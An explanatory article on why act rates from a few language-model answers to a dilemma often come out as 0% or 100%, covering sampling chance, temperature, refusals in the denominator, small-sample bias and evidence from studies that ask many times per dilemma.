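# Act Rates of 0% and 100% from a Few Model Answers to a Dilemma: How They Arise and What They Can Support

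## What an act rate is and how it is counted

An act rate is the share of a language model's answers to a dilemma in which the model chooses to act. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies also run them as agents, with surrounding software that carries out the model's decisions, such as sending an email, editing a file or placing an order. To learn how a model decides when a decision could do harm, evaluators describe the situation in a short text, ask the model to choose, and count its choices. Many ask only a handful of times per situation, or once. The total number of answers can still be large. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) reports 425,600 responses from 85 models to 640 versions of a car-crash dilemma, with each version mostly put to each model five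 times. With so few answers to each text, a model's act rate on a single text is often exactly 0% or 100%.

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder," and the agent finds a thumbnail image that fits the description. It can permanently delete the file, which counts as acting, or ask the user first, which counts as not acting. If an evaluator presents this situation to a model five times and the model chooses deletion every time, the results table lists an act rate of 100%. The instruction comes from Pochampally's *DelegationBench* (2026), which defines the act rate over five trials, but the five deletions are invented for illustration.

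An *answer* is one response that a model generates to one prompt in a fresh conversation. If the conversation already contained the model's first reply, its second would be a response to different text. A *cell* is all the answers that the evaluator collects for one combination of model, dilemma, wording and settings. "Wording" means the exact text, including the form of the question and the order of the options. If the model chooses deletion in *k* of the cell's *n* answers, the act rate is *k*/*n*, here 5/5.

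The *underlying rate*, *p*, is the share of acting answers that endless repetition under the same conditions would give. It is a property of the model under those conditions, and nobody observes it. The act rate describes only the five answers collected, which help to estimate *p*. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, make the same distinction for agents that succeed or fail at tasks. They separate a task's true success probability from the pass rate that an evaluator computes after *N* attempts, and they point out that the outcome varies randomly across repeated attempts while the probability stays the same. Two tasks with the same true probability can therefore show different pass rates after a few attempts. The same argument applies when the thing counted is acting rather than success.

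Milletarì and Kundu add that a success probability belongs to a particular agent and grader, since another agent may succeed more or less often at the same task. Similarly, the folder dilemma has an underlying act rate only for a particular model, text and settings. Settings can change unintentionally. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that omits the "effort" parameter, which controls how much the model reasons before it replies, now runs at medium effort, whereas the previous model, Claude Opus 5, ran at high. An evaluator who changes only the model's name in an old script that omits the parameter therefore also lowers the effort.

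*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, a 2026 study, examines models' priorities in forced choices and tests each condition in five variants. The model writes a new story for each variant before choosing, so the five answers form five cells of one answer each, not one cell of five. If all five choices agree, that is evidence that the priority survives a change of story, which five answers to one fixed text could not show. But it does not directly measure how often the model would repeat its choice on any one story.

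### Why the same prompt brings different answers

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the reply to the folder prompt has reached the point where the next token decides whether the model deletes or asks first, and "delete" has a probability of 90% and "ask" 10%. About one in ten replies will then ask first, even though the prompt is identical each time.

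Many current models generate some reasoning before they choose, and the software draws every token of that reasoning too. If one reply starts with a sentence about the file being unrecoverable and another with a sentence about clutter, the probability of the act may differ a good deal between them by the time the model chooses. The underlying rate is the average of these probabilities over all the reasoning the model could generate, weighted by how likely each version is.

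Temperature is the setting that narrows or widens the distribution before each draw. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for programmers, defines it as the "amount of randomness injected into the response", on a scale from 0 to 1 with 1 as the default. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico compares it to heat in a physical system. At low temperature the model tends to pick the most probable next token, and at high temperature it picks less probable ones more often. In the two-way choice above, halving the temperature would raise "delete" from 90% to almost 99%, and doubling it (where a provider allows that) would lower it to 75%, so a report of an act rate is incomplete without the temperature.

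A model's answers can vary between runs even at a temperature of 0, where the most probable token is supposed to be chosen every time. According to Anthropic's page, results even at 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that agents' overall benchmark scores still varied between runs at temperature 0, with standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points.

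Evaluators often cannot choose the temperature. A user in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes an error message rejecting a temperature of 0.1 because the model supported only the default of 1. Real Python, a site of programming tutorials, reports that Anthropic's interface rejects every value except 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. As a result, models in the same table can be run at different temperatures. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a mental-health evaluation of 20 models, used temperature 0 where the provider permitted it and the provider's default elsewhere.

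*AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, measured how much repeated attempts differ by running the same model, GLM-5.1, five times on each of 32 pairings of a task scenario with a user persona. Fifteen pairings passed the formal check all five times, and one failed all five times. The other sixteen had mixed results, though a single run would have shown each as a clean pass or a clean fail. Half is probably a high figure, because the team chose GLM-5.1 partly for being inconsistent enough to expose variance.

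### One answer or one batch

The phrase "a single sample" has two meanings. Milletarì and Kundu use "sample" for a single attempt, as do Samway and colleagues when they take five samples per dilemma. A statistician would more likely call all five answers together one sample of size five. So a warning that a result "rests on a single sample" may mean that *n* is 1, or that the evaluator collected only one small batch of answers.

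An evaluator who has only one answer cannot tell whether a second would have agreed with it. A single batch of five answers provides some repetition, but another batch from the same model might have contained an "ask first" and given a rate of 80%. Stating *n* and using the terms "answers" and "cells" is enough to distinguish the two situations.

The word "run" can also mislead. Bjarnason and colleagues observe that most papers on agent benchmarks compute their score from a single run per task, so *n* is 1 in every cell, however large the benchmark. They found that the overall score varies by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run is used. That much variation may be tolerable in an overall score, but each cell can only stay the same or move the full distance between 0% and 100%. The overall score varies less because many cells stay the same and changes in opposite directions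 partly cancel.

### The values a cell can take

A cell with *n* answers can have only *n* + 1 act rates: 0, 1/*n*, 2/*n* and so on up to 1. With one answer, the rate can only be 0% or 100%. With five answers, it can be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%.

In a cell of five answers, changing one answer moves the act rate by 20 points, so the rate can only be a multiple of 20%. If the model's underlying rate on the folder prompt is 90%, the nearest possible results are 80% and 100%, each off by 10 points, and improving the prompt or the grading would not remove this error. Ten answers can give a rate of 90%, but a rate of 95% requires twenty.

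The spacing between possible act rates gives readers a quick way to check published tables. Five answers cannot produce a rate of 75%, so if a study planned five answers per cell and reports 75% for one, at least one answer is missing. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that 84 calls to GPT-5 returned no content and that the researchers did not repeat them, which left each affected cell with four of its five repetitions. The study collected numerical ratings, but if it had collected choices to act or not, the possible act rates in those cells would have been 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

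The check fails at 0% and 100%, the two values that matter most here. Both are possible for every *n*, so a reader can't infer the number of answers from them. A rate of 100% may mean five deletions out of five answers, or one out of one.

### Refusals and the denominator

Some answers make no choice. The model may decline to pick an option, a safety filter may block the request, or the scoring program may be unable to read the reply. In the folder dilemma, asking the user first counts as choosing not to act, not as a refusal. Suppose two of five answers choose deletion, one asks first and two refuse. The act rate is 40% out of all five answers, or 67% out of the three that make a choice.

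Both figures are correct. The 40% tells how often this prompt leads to a deletion, and the 67% tells which way the model leans when it does decide. The trouble starts when a table prints one of them without naming the denominator, and it gets worse when the refusals outnumber the decisions:

| Deletes | Asks first | Refuses | Act rate among all answers | Act rate among answers that decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
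| 2 | 1 | 2 | 40% | 67% |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 40% | 100% |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0% | undefined |

In the row with two deletions and three refusals, leaving out the refusals raises the act rate from 40% to 100%, based on only two answers. In the bottom row, counting the five refusals gives 0%, the same rate that five careful questions to the user would give, so a reader who sees only the rate may wrongly conclude that the model was cautious.

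In a real case with a much larger cell, reported in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked GPT-4o 100 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, which kills one person and saves five. The model answered Yes 14 times, gave no clear answer 48 times and refused 21 times, which leaves 17 No answers. The Yes rate is 14% of all answers, which suggests that the model rarely endorses pulling the lever, but about 45% of the Yes and No answers, which suggests that it is close to evenly split. Himmelreich argues that researchers should analyse unclear answers and refusals rather than exclude them, partly because the wording of the question can cause refusals.

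Studies differ in whether they retry a model that gives no valid choice. Samway and colleagues retried whenever a model refused or broke the required format, up to ten attempts, until it gave a valid choice. This keeps their cells at full size, but the cells include only answers that made a choice. They report that many of the apparent refusals were formatting failures, which makes the policy easier to defend. *HealthBench-Psych* repeated a request only when the transmission had failed because, in its team's view, retrying until the model complies would misrepresent how it behaves in deployment. Pochampally likewise counts unreadable outputs as invalid and never reruns them.

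A study can also exclude refusals from scoring. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) flags them and does not score them. Flagged replies made up 4.30% of the primary trials, and most were on two veterinary dilemmas. For one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 118 of the 121 flagged items were replies in which the model engaged with the moral question but declined to place it on a numeric scale. Researchers have to decide whether such a reply is a refusal, a formatting error or a considered answer before they can calculate a percentage.

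When a safety classifier declines a request to Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's system returns a technically successful response with "refusal" as the stop reason, so a script that checks only for error codes will miss it. Developers can also have another model answer declined requests. This is sensible in a product, but in an evaluation it would record that model's answer as Opus 5.5's.

The denominator should be all answers when the question is what users will encounter. When the question is which option a model prefers, the denominator can be only the answers that choose an option, with the number of refusals reported beside the rate. Printing the raw counts (2 acts, 1 non-act, 2 refusals) takes little space and lets readers compute either rate.

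The original folder cell avoids these problems, since all five answers reach a decision and all five choose deletion. Its act rate of 100% is correctly computed, and it is a *unanimous* cell, one whose act rate is exactly 0% or 100%. Its value as evidence is still open. The cell may be unanimous by luck, or because the model nearly always answers this text in the same way. It also remains to be settled which underlying rates could have produced five deletions out of five, and whether the result holds beyond the tested wording, such as for the same dilemma in other words or for the model's readiness to act in general.

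## How chance alone produces 0% and 100%

Suppose the agent in the folder dilemma has an underlying rate of 80%: it deletes the file in four replies out of five over the long run and asks first in the rest. An evaluator who collects five answers may still see five deletions. Each answer comes from a fresh conversation, so none influences another, and the probabilities multiply. The chance of two deletions in two answers is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and the chance of five in five is 0.8⁵, about 33%. The cell would also be unanimous if the agent asked first all five times, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. For any underlying rate *p* and any number of answers *n*, the sum of the two is

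probability of a unanimous cell = *p*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The formula assumes that the answers are independent and that *p* is the same for each one. Differences in reasoning between replies do not break either assumption, because *p* is already an average over all the reasoning the model might generate. Reusing a random seed, the number from which the software derives its random draws, does break independence, since five requests with the same seed may return nearly identical answers.

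The table gives the probability of a unanimous cell for four underlying rates. The probabilities are symmetric around 50%, so the row for 80% also holds for 20%.

| Underlying rate | *n* = 1 | *n* = 3 | *n* = 5 | *n* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 25% | 6.25% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 100% | 37% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 100% | 52% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 100% | 73% | 59% | 35% |

With one answer, the formula reduces to *p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 whatever *p* is. Every cell therefore shows 0% or 100%, even if the model is equally likely to act or not. Models can be undecided about serious choices. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) put identical prompts about international crises to eight models, five times each. On 11% of the prompts with five valid answers, the same model chose no escalation at least once and nuclear escalation at least once. With a single answer to one of those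 prompts, whichever option the model happened to choose would have been recorded at 100%.

How often a single answer misleads depends on the prompts. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models and labelled each reply as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. At temperature 1, a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the result of repeated sampling 90.3% of the time. Agreement was this high partly because the model refused most of these requests nearly every time.

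Ten answers reveal variation far more often than three do, but a model with a rate of 90% still produces a unanimous cell of ten about a third of the time. The dependence on *n* also distorts comparisons, because a model asked three times per dilemma will look more consistent than an identical model asked eight times. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) applies the same formula to repeated decisions by software agents and finds that a 90% tendency gives unanimity in 73% of cases with three trials but about 43% with eight.

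### Fifty dilemmas at the same rate

Imagine an evaluation of 50 dilemmas with five answers to each, and a model whose underlying rate is 80% on every one of them. The model has no fixed answer to any dilemma, and no dilemma differs from another in how often it acts. On average, the results would look like this:

| Acting answers out of five | Act rate | Expected number of dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
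| 5 | 100% | 16.4 |
| 4 | 80% | 20.5 |
| 3 | 60% | 10.2 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0% | 0.02 |

About 16 cells come out unanimous, and in another run the number would usually fall between 10 and 23. A reader who took the act rates at face value would conclude that the model always acts in 16 of the dilemmas and leans against acting in about three. The reader could easily attribute the unanimous results to something the 16 dilemmas have in common, such as a larger benefit or a less sympathetic victim, but that explanation would be wrong because their act rates differ from the others only by chance.

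If the evaluation were repeated, each of the 16 unanimous dilemmas would have the same 33% chance as before of being unanimous, so only about five of them would be unanimous again. About 11 of the other 34 would also be unanimous, so the total would hardly change, but most of the dilemmas on the list would be different.

With five answers per dilemma and an act rate of 80%, chance exaggerates the model's tendency but very seldom reverses it. A cell is 1,024 times as likely to show 100% as 0%. But if the evaluator had asked only once per dilemma, about 40 cells would show 100% and about 10 would show 0%, and the model would appear to hold firm and opposite positions on two groups of dilemmas.

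A rate of 80% seems realistic for many models and questions, although some models answer almost every item the same way each time. *GYROval* (2026), which ran each item on cultural values 30 or 50 times, reports a median self-consistency near 99.5%. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations about moral vignettes in healthcare, ten times per condition. The median share of answers that went to a model's most common choice was between 63% and 84%, depending on the question. Those questions used five- and seven-point scales, so merging the points into two options would raise the shares. With a two-way choice, Himmelreich found rates of 43% to 71% for OpenAI's reasoning models on the footbridge dilemma, where saving five people means pushing one off a bridge. At those rates, a cell of five answers would be unanimous about 6% to 18% of the time.

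The number of unanimous cells alone cannot show how many arose by chance. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, all five answers were identical on 43% of prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. A model that gave its most common answer 84% of the time on every prompt would produce roughly the same overall figure. So would a model that had a fixed answer to 40% of prompts and chose between two options with equal probability on the rest. Agreement also depends on how researchers group the options. When the benchmark's team counted answers in the same tier (no escalation, conventional or nuclear) as agreeing, agreement rose from 43% to 53%, though the answers were unchanged. Reducing a longer list of options to "acts" and "does not act" has the same effect.

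### A stability test with three answers

Some studies test whether a model's answers are unanimous. In one small, informal experiment, the experimenter turned ten dilemmas from philosophy into yes/no questions and asked Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Large 2512 and Qwen 2.5 72B each question three times, in separate sessions. One question, from Machiavelli, was whether a new ruler should order a single severe public punishment to deter later bloodshed. The experimenter then added a strong argument for the opposite position and asked three more times. A model that answered yes all three times before and all three times after counted as fully stable, and one that went from three yeses to three noes counted as a full flip.

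Of the 30 pairs of model and dilemma, 24 showed no flips, four flipped in part and two flipped completely. Mistral never changed an answer, while Qwen and Llama each changed on three dilemmas. The experimenter concluded that the models differ in consistent ways and that the changes are not random, but cautioned that a model might keep its answer merely because it is less prone to agree with new input.

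A model must give the same answer all six times to count as fully stable. A model with an underlying act rate of 80% that ignored the counterargument would do so with a probability of 0.8⁶ + 0.2⁶, or about 26%. If its first three answers agreed, the other three would match them about half the time. So a pass on one dilemma is weak evidence that the model has a settled position on it.

A model can also ignore the counterargument and still not pass. After three yeses, the same 80% model would give exactly one no in its next three answers 38% of the time, which would count as one flip out of three. Three of the four partial changes were of this size, so the counterargument isn't needed to explain them. In the fourth, Qwen switched twice out of three on the Machiavelli question, which the 80% model would do about 10% of the time.

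Complete reversals are much harder to attribute to luck. A model with an underlying act rate of 80% that ignores the counterargument has a 0.8% chance of giving three answers one way and then three the other way, and at any underlying rate the chance is at most about 3%. The two complete reversals are therefore the experiment's best evidence that the counterarguments had an effect. Llama reversed on whether an envoy may deceive an abandoned veteran to recover his bow and end a war, and Qwen reversed on whether a reckless driver who kills a pedestrian deserves a harsher judgment than an equally reckless driver who does not.

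The 30 pairs can rule out some possibilities that a single pair cannot. If every pair had a rate of 80%, about eight would have passed, not 24. For 24 passes to be expected, the pairs would have to share a rate of about 96%. If all ten of Mistral's pairs had a rate of 80%, it would be nearly impossible for all ten to pass, as they did, so Mistral must answer most of these questions very consistently. But any one of the ten questions could still have a rate of 80% and have produced the same answer six times by chance. Three more answers without the counterargument, as a control, would have shown how often the models change their answers anyway.

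### Why unanimous cells persuade readers

Five identical answers look like a pattern, but small samples produce such results by chance more easily than most people expect. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) argued that people expect a small random sample to resemble the population it came from. The law of large numbers guarantees this resemblance for very large samples. The title is an ironic name for the belief that the law also applies to small ones.

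Tversky and Kahneman's evidence came from questionnaires they gave to people who used statistics in their work, at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association. One question described an experiment on 20 subjects that had given a statistically significant result in favour of the researcher's theory (*z* = 2.23). Respondents estimated the probability that a further group of 10 subjects would give a significant result on its own, by a one-tailed test. The median answer was 0.85, but Tversky and Kahneman considered 0.48 a much more reasonable estimate. Only 9 of the 84 respondents gave an answer between 0.40 and 0.60.

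The paper also gives an example very similar to a cell of five answers. A psychologist studies which of two toys infants prefer, and four of the first five infants choose the same toy. Many psychologists would feel some confidence that the preference was real, but if infants had no preference, a split at least that lopsided would still occur with a probability of 3/8. In that case, all five would choose the same toy with a probability of 1/16, the 6.25% in the first table above.

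Another question described a doctoral student who repeats a study and gets a weaker result in the same direction. The most common recommendation, chosen by 30 respondents, was to look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups, although the difference was far from significant. Tversky and Kahneman thought the belief survives experience because people who find a cause for every discrepancy seldom notice sampling variation. A reader who finds a cause for the 100% rates in 16 of 50 dilemmas is making the same mistake.

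The 1971 paper is weak evidence for such a well-known claim. Syed (2023), in *Should we believe in the “belief in the law of small numbers”?*, an editor's recommendation of a planned replication, calls the article "shockingly sparse" on its method, sample and findings, and says that, to the editor's knowledge, nobody had replicated it. Related experiments are consistent with the claim, though. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 hospital problem, reproduced in *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, one hospital has about 45 births a day and another about 15. Participants had to say which hospital records more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies are boys. The answer is the smaller one, which would have about 55 such days against the larger one's 25 if half of all babies are boys. Only 10 of 50 participants chose it, and 28 thought the two would be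 about equal. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, paid participants for accuracy and found that they overestimated how often short sequences of coin flips are balanced between heads and tails. People with that expectation will be too quick to rule out luck when they see five identical answers.

In *Can we shift belief in the ‘Law of Small Numbers’?*, Bishop, Thompson and Parker (2022) gave 100 people with a background in science or social science a six-question quiz on the effect of sample size. Before training, a fifth of them got no questions right, and only two people got more than four right. On some questions, participants asked for more data even when the sample was already large enough, which is not the kind of error Tversky and Kahneman would predict.

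Bishop and colleagues also had the participants play a game in which they watched samples grow and judged whether two groups really differed. Their judgments in the game improved with practice, but their quiz scores did not. Tversky and Kahneman had doubted that research experience would cure the bias, and they recommended doing the computation as a precaution.

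## When a model really does answer the same way almost every time

When a model deletes in five answers out of five, its underlying rate on that wording may be close to 100%. At an underlying rate of 99%, all five answers show the act 95% of the time, and at 99.9% they almost always do. The measured act rate is then right or very nearly right, and more answers would hardly change it. A model with a lower underlying rate can also produce five out of five by luck, and a results table would look the same. It therefore matters how often models are this consistent and whether an evaluator can tell when they are.

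### How temperature can fix an answer

The simplest case is a model that answers at once with one of two options. The model gives each option a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before it converts them into probabilities. The probability of acting is then

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

where *d* is the score for acting minus the score for not acting, *T* is the temperature, and e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, *d* is 0 and the model acts half the time at any temperature. If acting has the higher score, lowering the temperature pushes *p* towards 100%. With a gap of 2, the formula gives:

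| Temperature | Underlying rate | Chance that five answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 53% |
| 0.7 | 95% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 91% |
| 0.2 | 99.995% | over 99.9% |

The model and its scores are the same in every row, and only the evaluator's temperature setting differs. A unanimous cell collected at a low temperature therefore shows which option scored higher but gives little information about the size of the gap. A gap of 0.5, which gives a rate of 62% at temperature 1, gives 92% at 0.2, and as the temperature approaches 0, *p* approaches 100% however small the gap. At temperature 1, a rate above 99% requires a gap of nearly 5, so unanimity there is better evidence of a strong preference.

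The formula fails for models that reason before they answer, because the gap changes with the reasoning. Suppose that in nine replies out of ten the agent's reasoning about the thumbnail leads to a gap of 6 in favour of deleting, and in the tenth to a gap of 6 in favour of asking. The final choice in each reply is 99.8% certain once the reasoning is done, but the underlying rate of deleting is only about 90%. Temperature also affects every word of the reasoning, so no single gap can predict what a change of temperature would do.

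Reasoning can also move a rate towards 0% or 100%. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* includes a choice between two kidney patients, one of whom has a history of harmful behaviour such as smoking, with "decide randomly" as a third option. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the kidney to the patient without that history in 32.8% of answers with reasoning off and 1.7% with it on. If those averages held in every cell, five answers would all agree on whether to favour that patient about 14% of the time without reasoning and 92% of the time with it.

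### Cells of 100 answers

Only cells with many answers can show how common such extreme rates are. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, made 100 requests per cell. Their prompts cast a model as a robot that can help only one of two parties, for example three wheelchair users or one during the evacuation of a smoke-filled hotel. The parties differ in number, age or social status. Each of nine scenarios appears in four languages (English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish) and four prompt styles, which makes 144 cells per model. Four models answered at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 57,600 decisions.

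In 302 of the 576 cells (52.4%), all 100 answers were the same. The table shows the number of unanimous cells for each model and type of dilemma.

| Model | Many or few (of 48) | Young or old (of 48) | Higher or lower status (of 48) | All (of 144) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 21 | 29 | 92 (63.9%) |
| DeepSeek | 38 | 25 | 24 | 87 (60.4%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 34 | 20 | 22 | 76 (52.8%) |
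| Mistral Large | 21 | 11 | 15 | 47 (32.6%) |

Almost all of the 302 cells must have underlying rates very close to 0% or 100%, because luck cannot explain them as it can explain five identical answers out of five. A model with an underlying rate of 80% would give the same answer 100 times in a row about twice in ten billion attempts. At 95% the chance is 0.6%, and it reaches one half only at about 99.3%.

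These near-certain answers favour the lower-status person in some dilemmas and the higher-status person in others. When a CEO and a homeless patient both needed rehabilitation, nine of 16 cells had GPT-4o choosing the homeless patient in all 100 answers. When a celebrity and an ordinary traveller both needed a ticket rebooked, it chose the celebrity every time in 14 of 16 cells. Such a contrast can arise by chance when each dilemma is asked only once, but here each cell has 100 answers.

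The style of prompt made as much difference as the model. With a plain prompt, 59.0% of cells were unanimous. A added line about the country where the robot works raised this to 66.7%. When Ng and Kasneci also asked the models to think step by step, the figure fell to 27.1%, and in 80 of those 144 cells at least six answers went against the majority. Adding examples of the country's moral tendencies to the step-by-step prompt raised it to 56.9%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model that is consistent under one style of prompt will be consistent under another.

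The 52.4% figure probably overstates how fixed the answers would be under other conditions, partly because of the temperature. When a prompt asks for the decision first, a rate of 99.3% at temperature 0.7 corresponds to 97% at temperature 1, and the chance of 100 identical answers falls from about one half to 5%. The code also retried replies that contained no valid choice, so refusals could not keep a cell from being unanimous.

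Some of the unanimous cells may also reflect a bias toward whichever option comes first. Option A was always the larger group, the younger person or the person of higher status, and every answer was A in 238 of the 302 unanimous cells. Such a bias cannot explain the other 64, where every answer was B. Ng and Kasneci tested for it by subtracting 5 or 10 percentage points from every share of A answers, but this cannot show which cells would have stayed unanimous with the options swapped.

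The experiments date from April 2025, so the models are also old. The paper calls one of them DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, but lists its identifier as "deepseek-chat", so it may have been a different DeepSeek model that answers without reasoning first.

### Newer models and a choice of four responses

More recent models can be at least as consistent, even with reasoning switched on. Pochampally asked ten models whether an agent should go ahead with a proposed action in 156 scenarios, five times per scenario. Depending on the model, all five answers were identical in 52.6% to 93.6% of scenarios. The models also answered 48 of the scenarios in four other formats: the same options in varied order, shorter wording, policy-style wording, and an open-ended question. The table's last column shows the largest change in each model's overall act rate from the original format.

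| Model | Scenarios with five identical answers | Largest change in act rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.6% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.7% | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.0% | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 84.6% | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.1% | 8.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 23.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.6% | 47.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 66.0% | 52.5 |
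| Qwen 3.6 27B | 52.6% | 17.5 |

These percentages count agreement on one of four responses: act, ask for permission, ask for missing information, or refuse. Merging the last three into "does not act" can only raise agreement, so the share of scenarios with an act rate of 0% or 100% is at least as high as the table shows, and probably higher. Invalid answers, 53 out of 780, also lowered Qwen's figure.

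Models were about as consistent on scenarios that divided people as on those that did not. Three human annotators also labelled every scenario. On average, a model gave five identical answers in 81% of the scenarios where the annotators split two to one, and in 78% of those where all three agreed. Consistent answers are therefore no sign that a scenario was easy or that the answer is correct.

Models that repeated their answers more also tended to change less between formats. The rank correlation is −0.733, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. With only ten models, this is a loose pattern with clear exceptions. GPT-5.6 Terra gave five identical answers in 84.6% of scenarios, yet its act rate changed by 30 points when the question was posed as a policy. Qwen was the least consistent of the ten but changed by only 17.5 points. Repetition measures how consistently a model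 answers one wording, so a model that repeats itself can still answer differently in another format.

### More unanimous cells than an even spread would give

To judge whether a share of unanimous cells is high, an evaluator needs something to compare it with. One natural comparison is a set of dilemmas whose underlying rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with as many near 10% as near 50% or 90%. The chance that one cell is unanimous is *p*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as before. Averaged over all values of *p* from 0 to 1, each of the two terms comes to 1/(*n* + 1), so the expected share of unanimous cells is

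2 / (*n* + 1)

If underlying act rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, half of cells would be unanimous with three answers per cell, one third with five, 18% with ten and 2% with 100. At 2%, the robot experiment would have had about 11 unanimous cells out of 576, but it had 302. In Pochampally's data, the same assumption would make one third of cells unanimous on acting or not acting, but even Qwen's share is at least 52.6%. Both results show that many underlying rates are close to 0% or 100%.

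GPT-OSS-20B must have been far less consistent in some scenarios than in others, though. If it gave its most common response at the same rate in every scenario, that rate would have to be about 92% to produce five identical answers 66% of the time. At that rate, at least four of the five answers would match in about 95% of scenarios, but they matched in only 81.4%. The model's average rate therefore doesn't describe either the more consistent or the less consistent scenarios well.

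The surplus of unanimous cells doesn't show which cells reflect a fixed answer and which came out unanimous by luck. If a model answers 100 dilemmas five times each, with a fixed answer on 60 of them and an underlying act rate of 80% on the other 40, the evaluator will see about 73 unanimous cells. These are the 60 fixed ones and 13 that came out unanimous by luck, and the evaluator can't tell from the table which 13 those are. With ten more answers per dilemma, only one or two of the 13 would be likely to stay unanimous.

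The reason so many rates are extreme is less clear. A plausible cause is post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, in which developers train it to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Repeatedly rewarding one kind of answer should widen the gap between its score and those of the alternatives. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* cites several studies from 2026 that found little diversity in models' answers, but does not test a cause. Ng and Kasneci could not explain why Mistral Large varied more than the others, because little about its training is public. A direct test would put the same dilemmas to a model before and after post-training and compare the underlying rates.

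### Whether one answer is enough

These results suggest that an evaluator could save money by asking a nearly deterministic model only once, because a second answer would almost always match the first. Some models are that consistent. In Pochampally's data, two answers from Claude Opus 4.8 to the same scenario agreed 97% of the time on average. For Qwen the figure was 74%, so a second answer would have differed from the first about a quarter of the time.

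The shortcut fails as an argument about a particular cell, because one answer is very weak evidence that the cell is near-deterministic. If the underlying deletion rate for the folder prompt is either 99% or 70%, a single deletion has a probability of 0.99 or 0.70, which favours the higher rate by only 1.4 to 1. Five deletions out of five have a probability of 0.951 or 0.168, which favours the higher rate by 5.7 to 1. It takes nine in a row to pass 20 to 1. Separating 99% from 90% is harder, since five deletions out of five favour the higher rate by just 1.6 to 1.

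The shortcut is easier to defend when the evaluator has already tested the same model. Suppose those tests showed that, among the dilemmas where the model leans towards acting, 80% have an act rate of 99% and the rest have a rate of 70%. Before the model answers a new dilemma of this kind, there is an 80% probability that its rate is 99%. One deletion raises that probability to 85%, and five deletions raise it to 96%. After a single answer, then, nearly all of the evaluator's confidence comes from the earlier tests, which required repeated answers. Those tests also have to match the new evaluation closely. In the robot experiment, the share of unanimous cells ranged from 33% to 64% between models and from 27% to 67% between styles of prompt.

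Researchers sometimes determine a model's position by asking a question a few times and keeping the most common answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) did this before having four models debate 300 moral and political questions. Each model answered every question five times, and its most common answer was treated as its belief. This method is safer than asking once, but by itself it records a three-to-two split the same way as five identical answers. If a model gives one of two answers 60% of the time, the other answer will still be the more common of five 32% of the time. Carro and colleagues reduced this risk by also measuring how much the answers varied and by rewording every question. They dropped every question on which any of the four models became inconsistent, which left 145.

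Near-determinism is a reason to collect fewer repetitions only when the aim is to describe models in general, or one model's average over many dilemmas. The money for a tenth identical answer is then usually better spent on another model or another dilemma. Ten nearly identical answers from one model provide almost no information about how other models would answer. Counting each answer separately would therefore make the results look more certain than they are, so *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* bases its main comparisons on one average per model configuration.

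### Reading the option probabilities

Some providers let evaluators see the probabilities from which the software draws each token, given as natural logarithms. An evaluator can then calculate the underlying rate from one reply instead of estimating it from many. The prompt must ask the model to answer at once with a single token, such as A for deleting and B for asking. If the logarithms are −0.02 for A and −3.91 for B, the probabilities are 98% and 2%. At that rate, five ordinary answers would all be deletions 90% of the time, giving an act rate of 100%. The difference between the two logarithms, 3.89, is the gap *d* in the temperature formula, which gives a rate of 99.6% at a temperature of 0.7.

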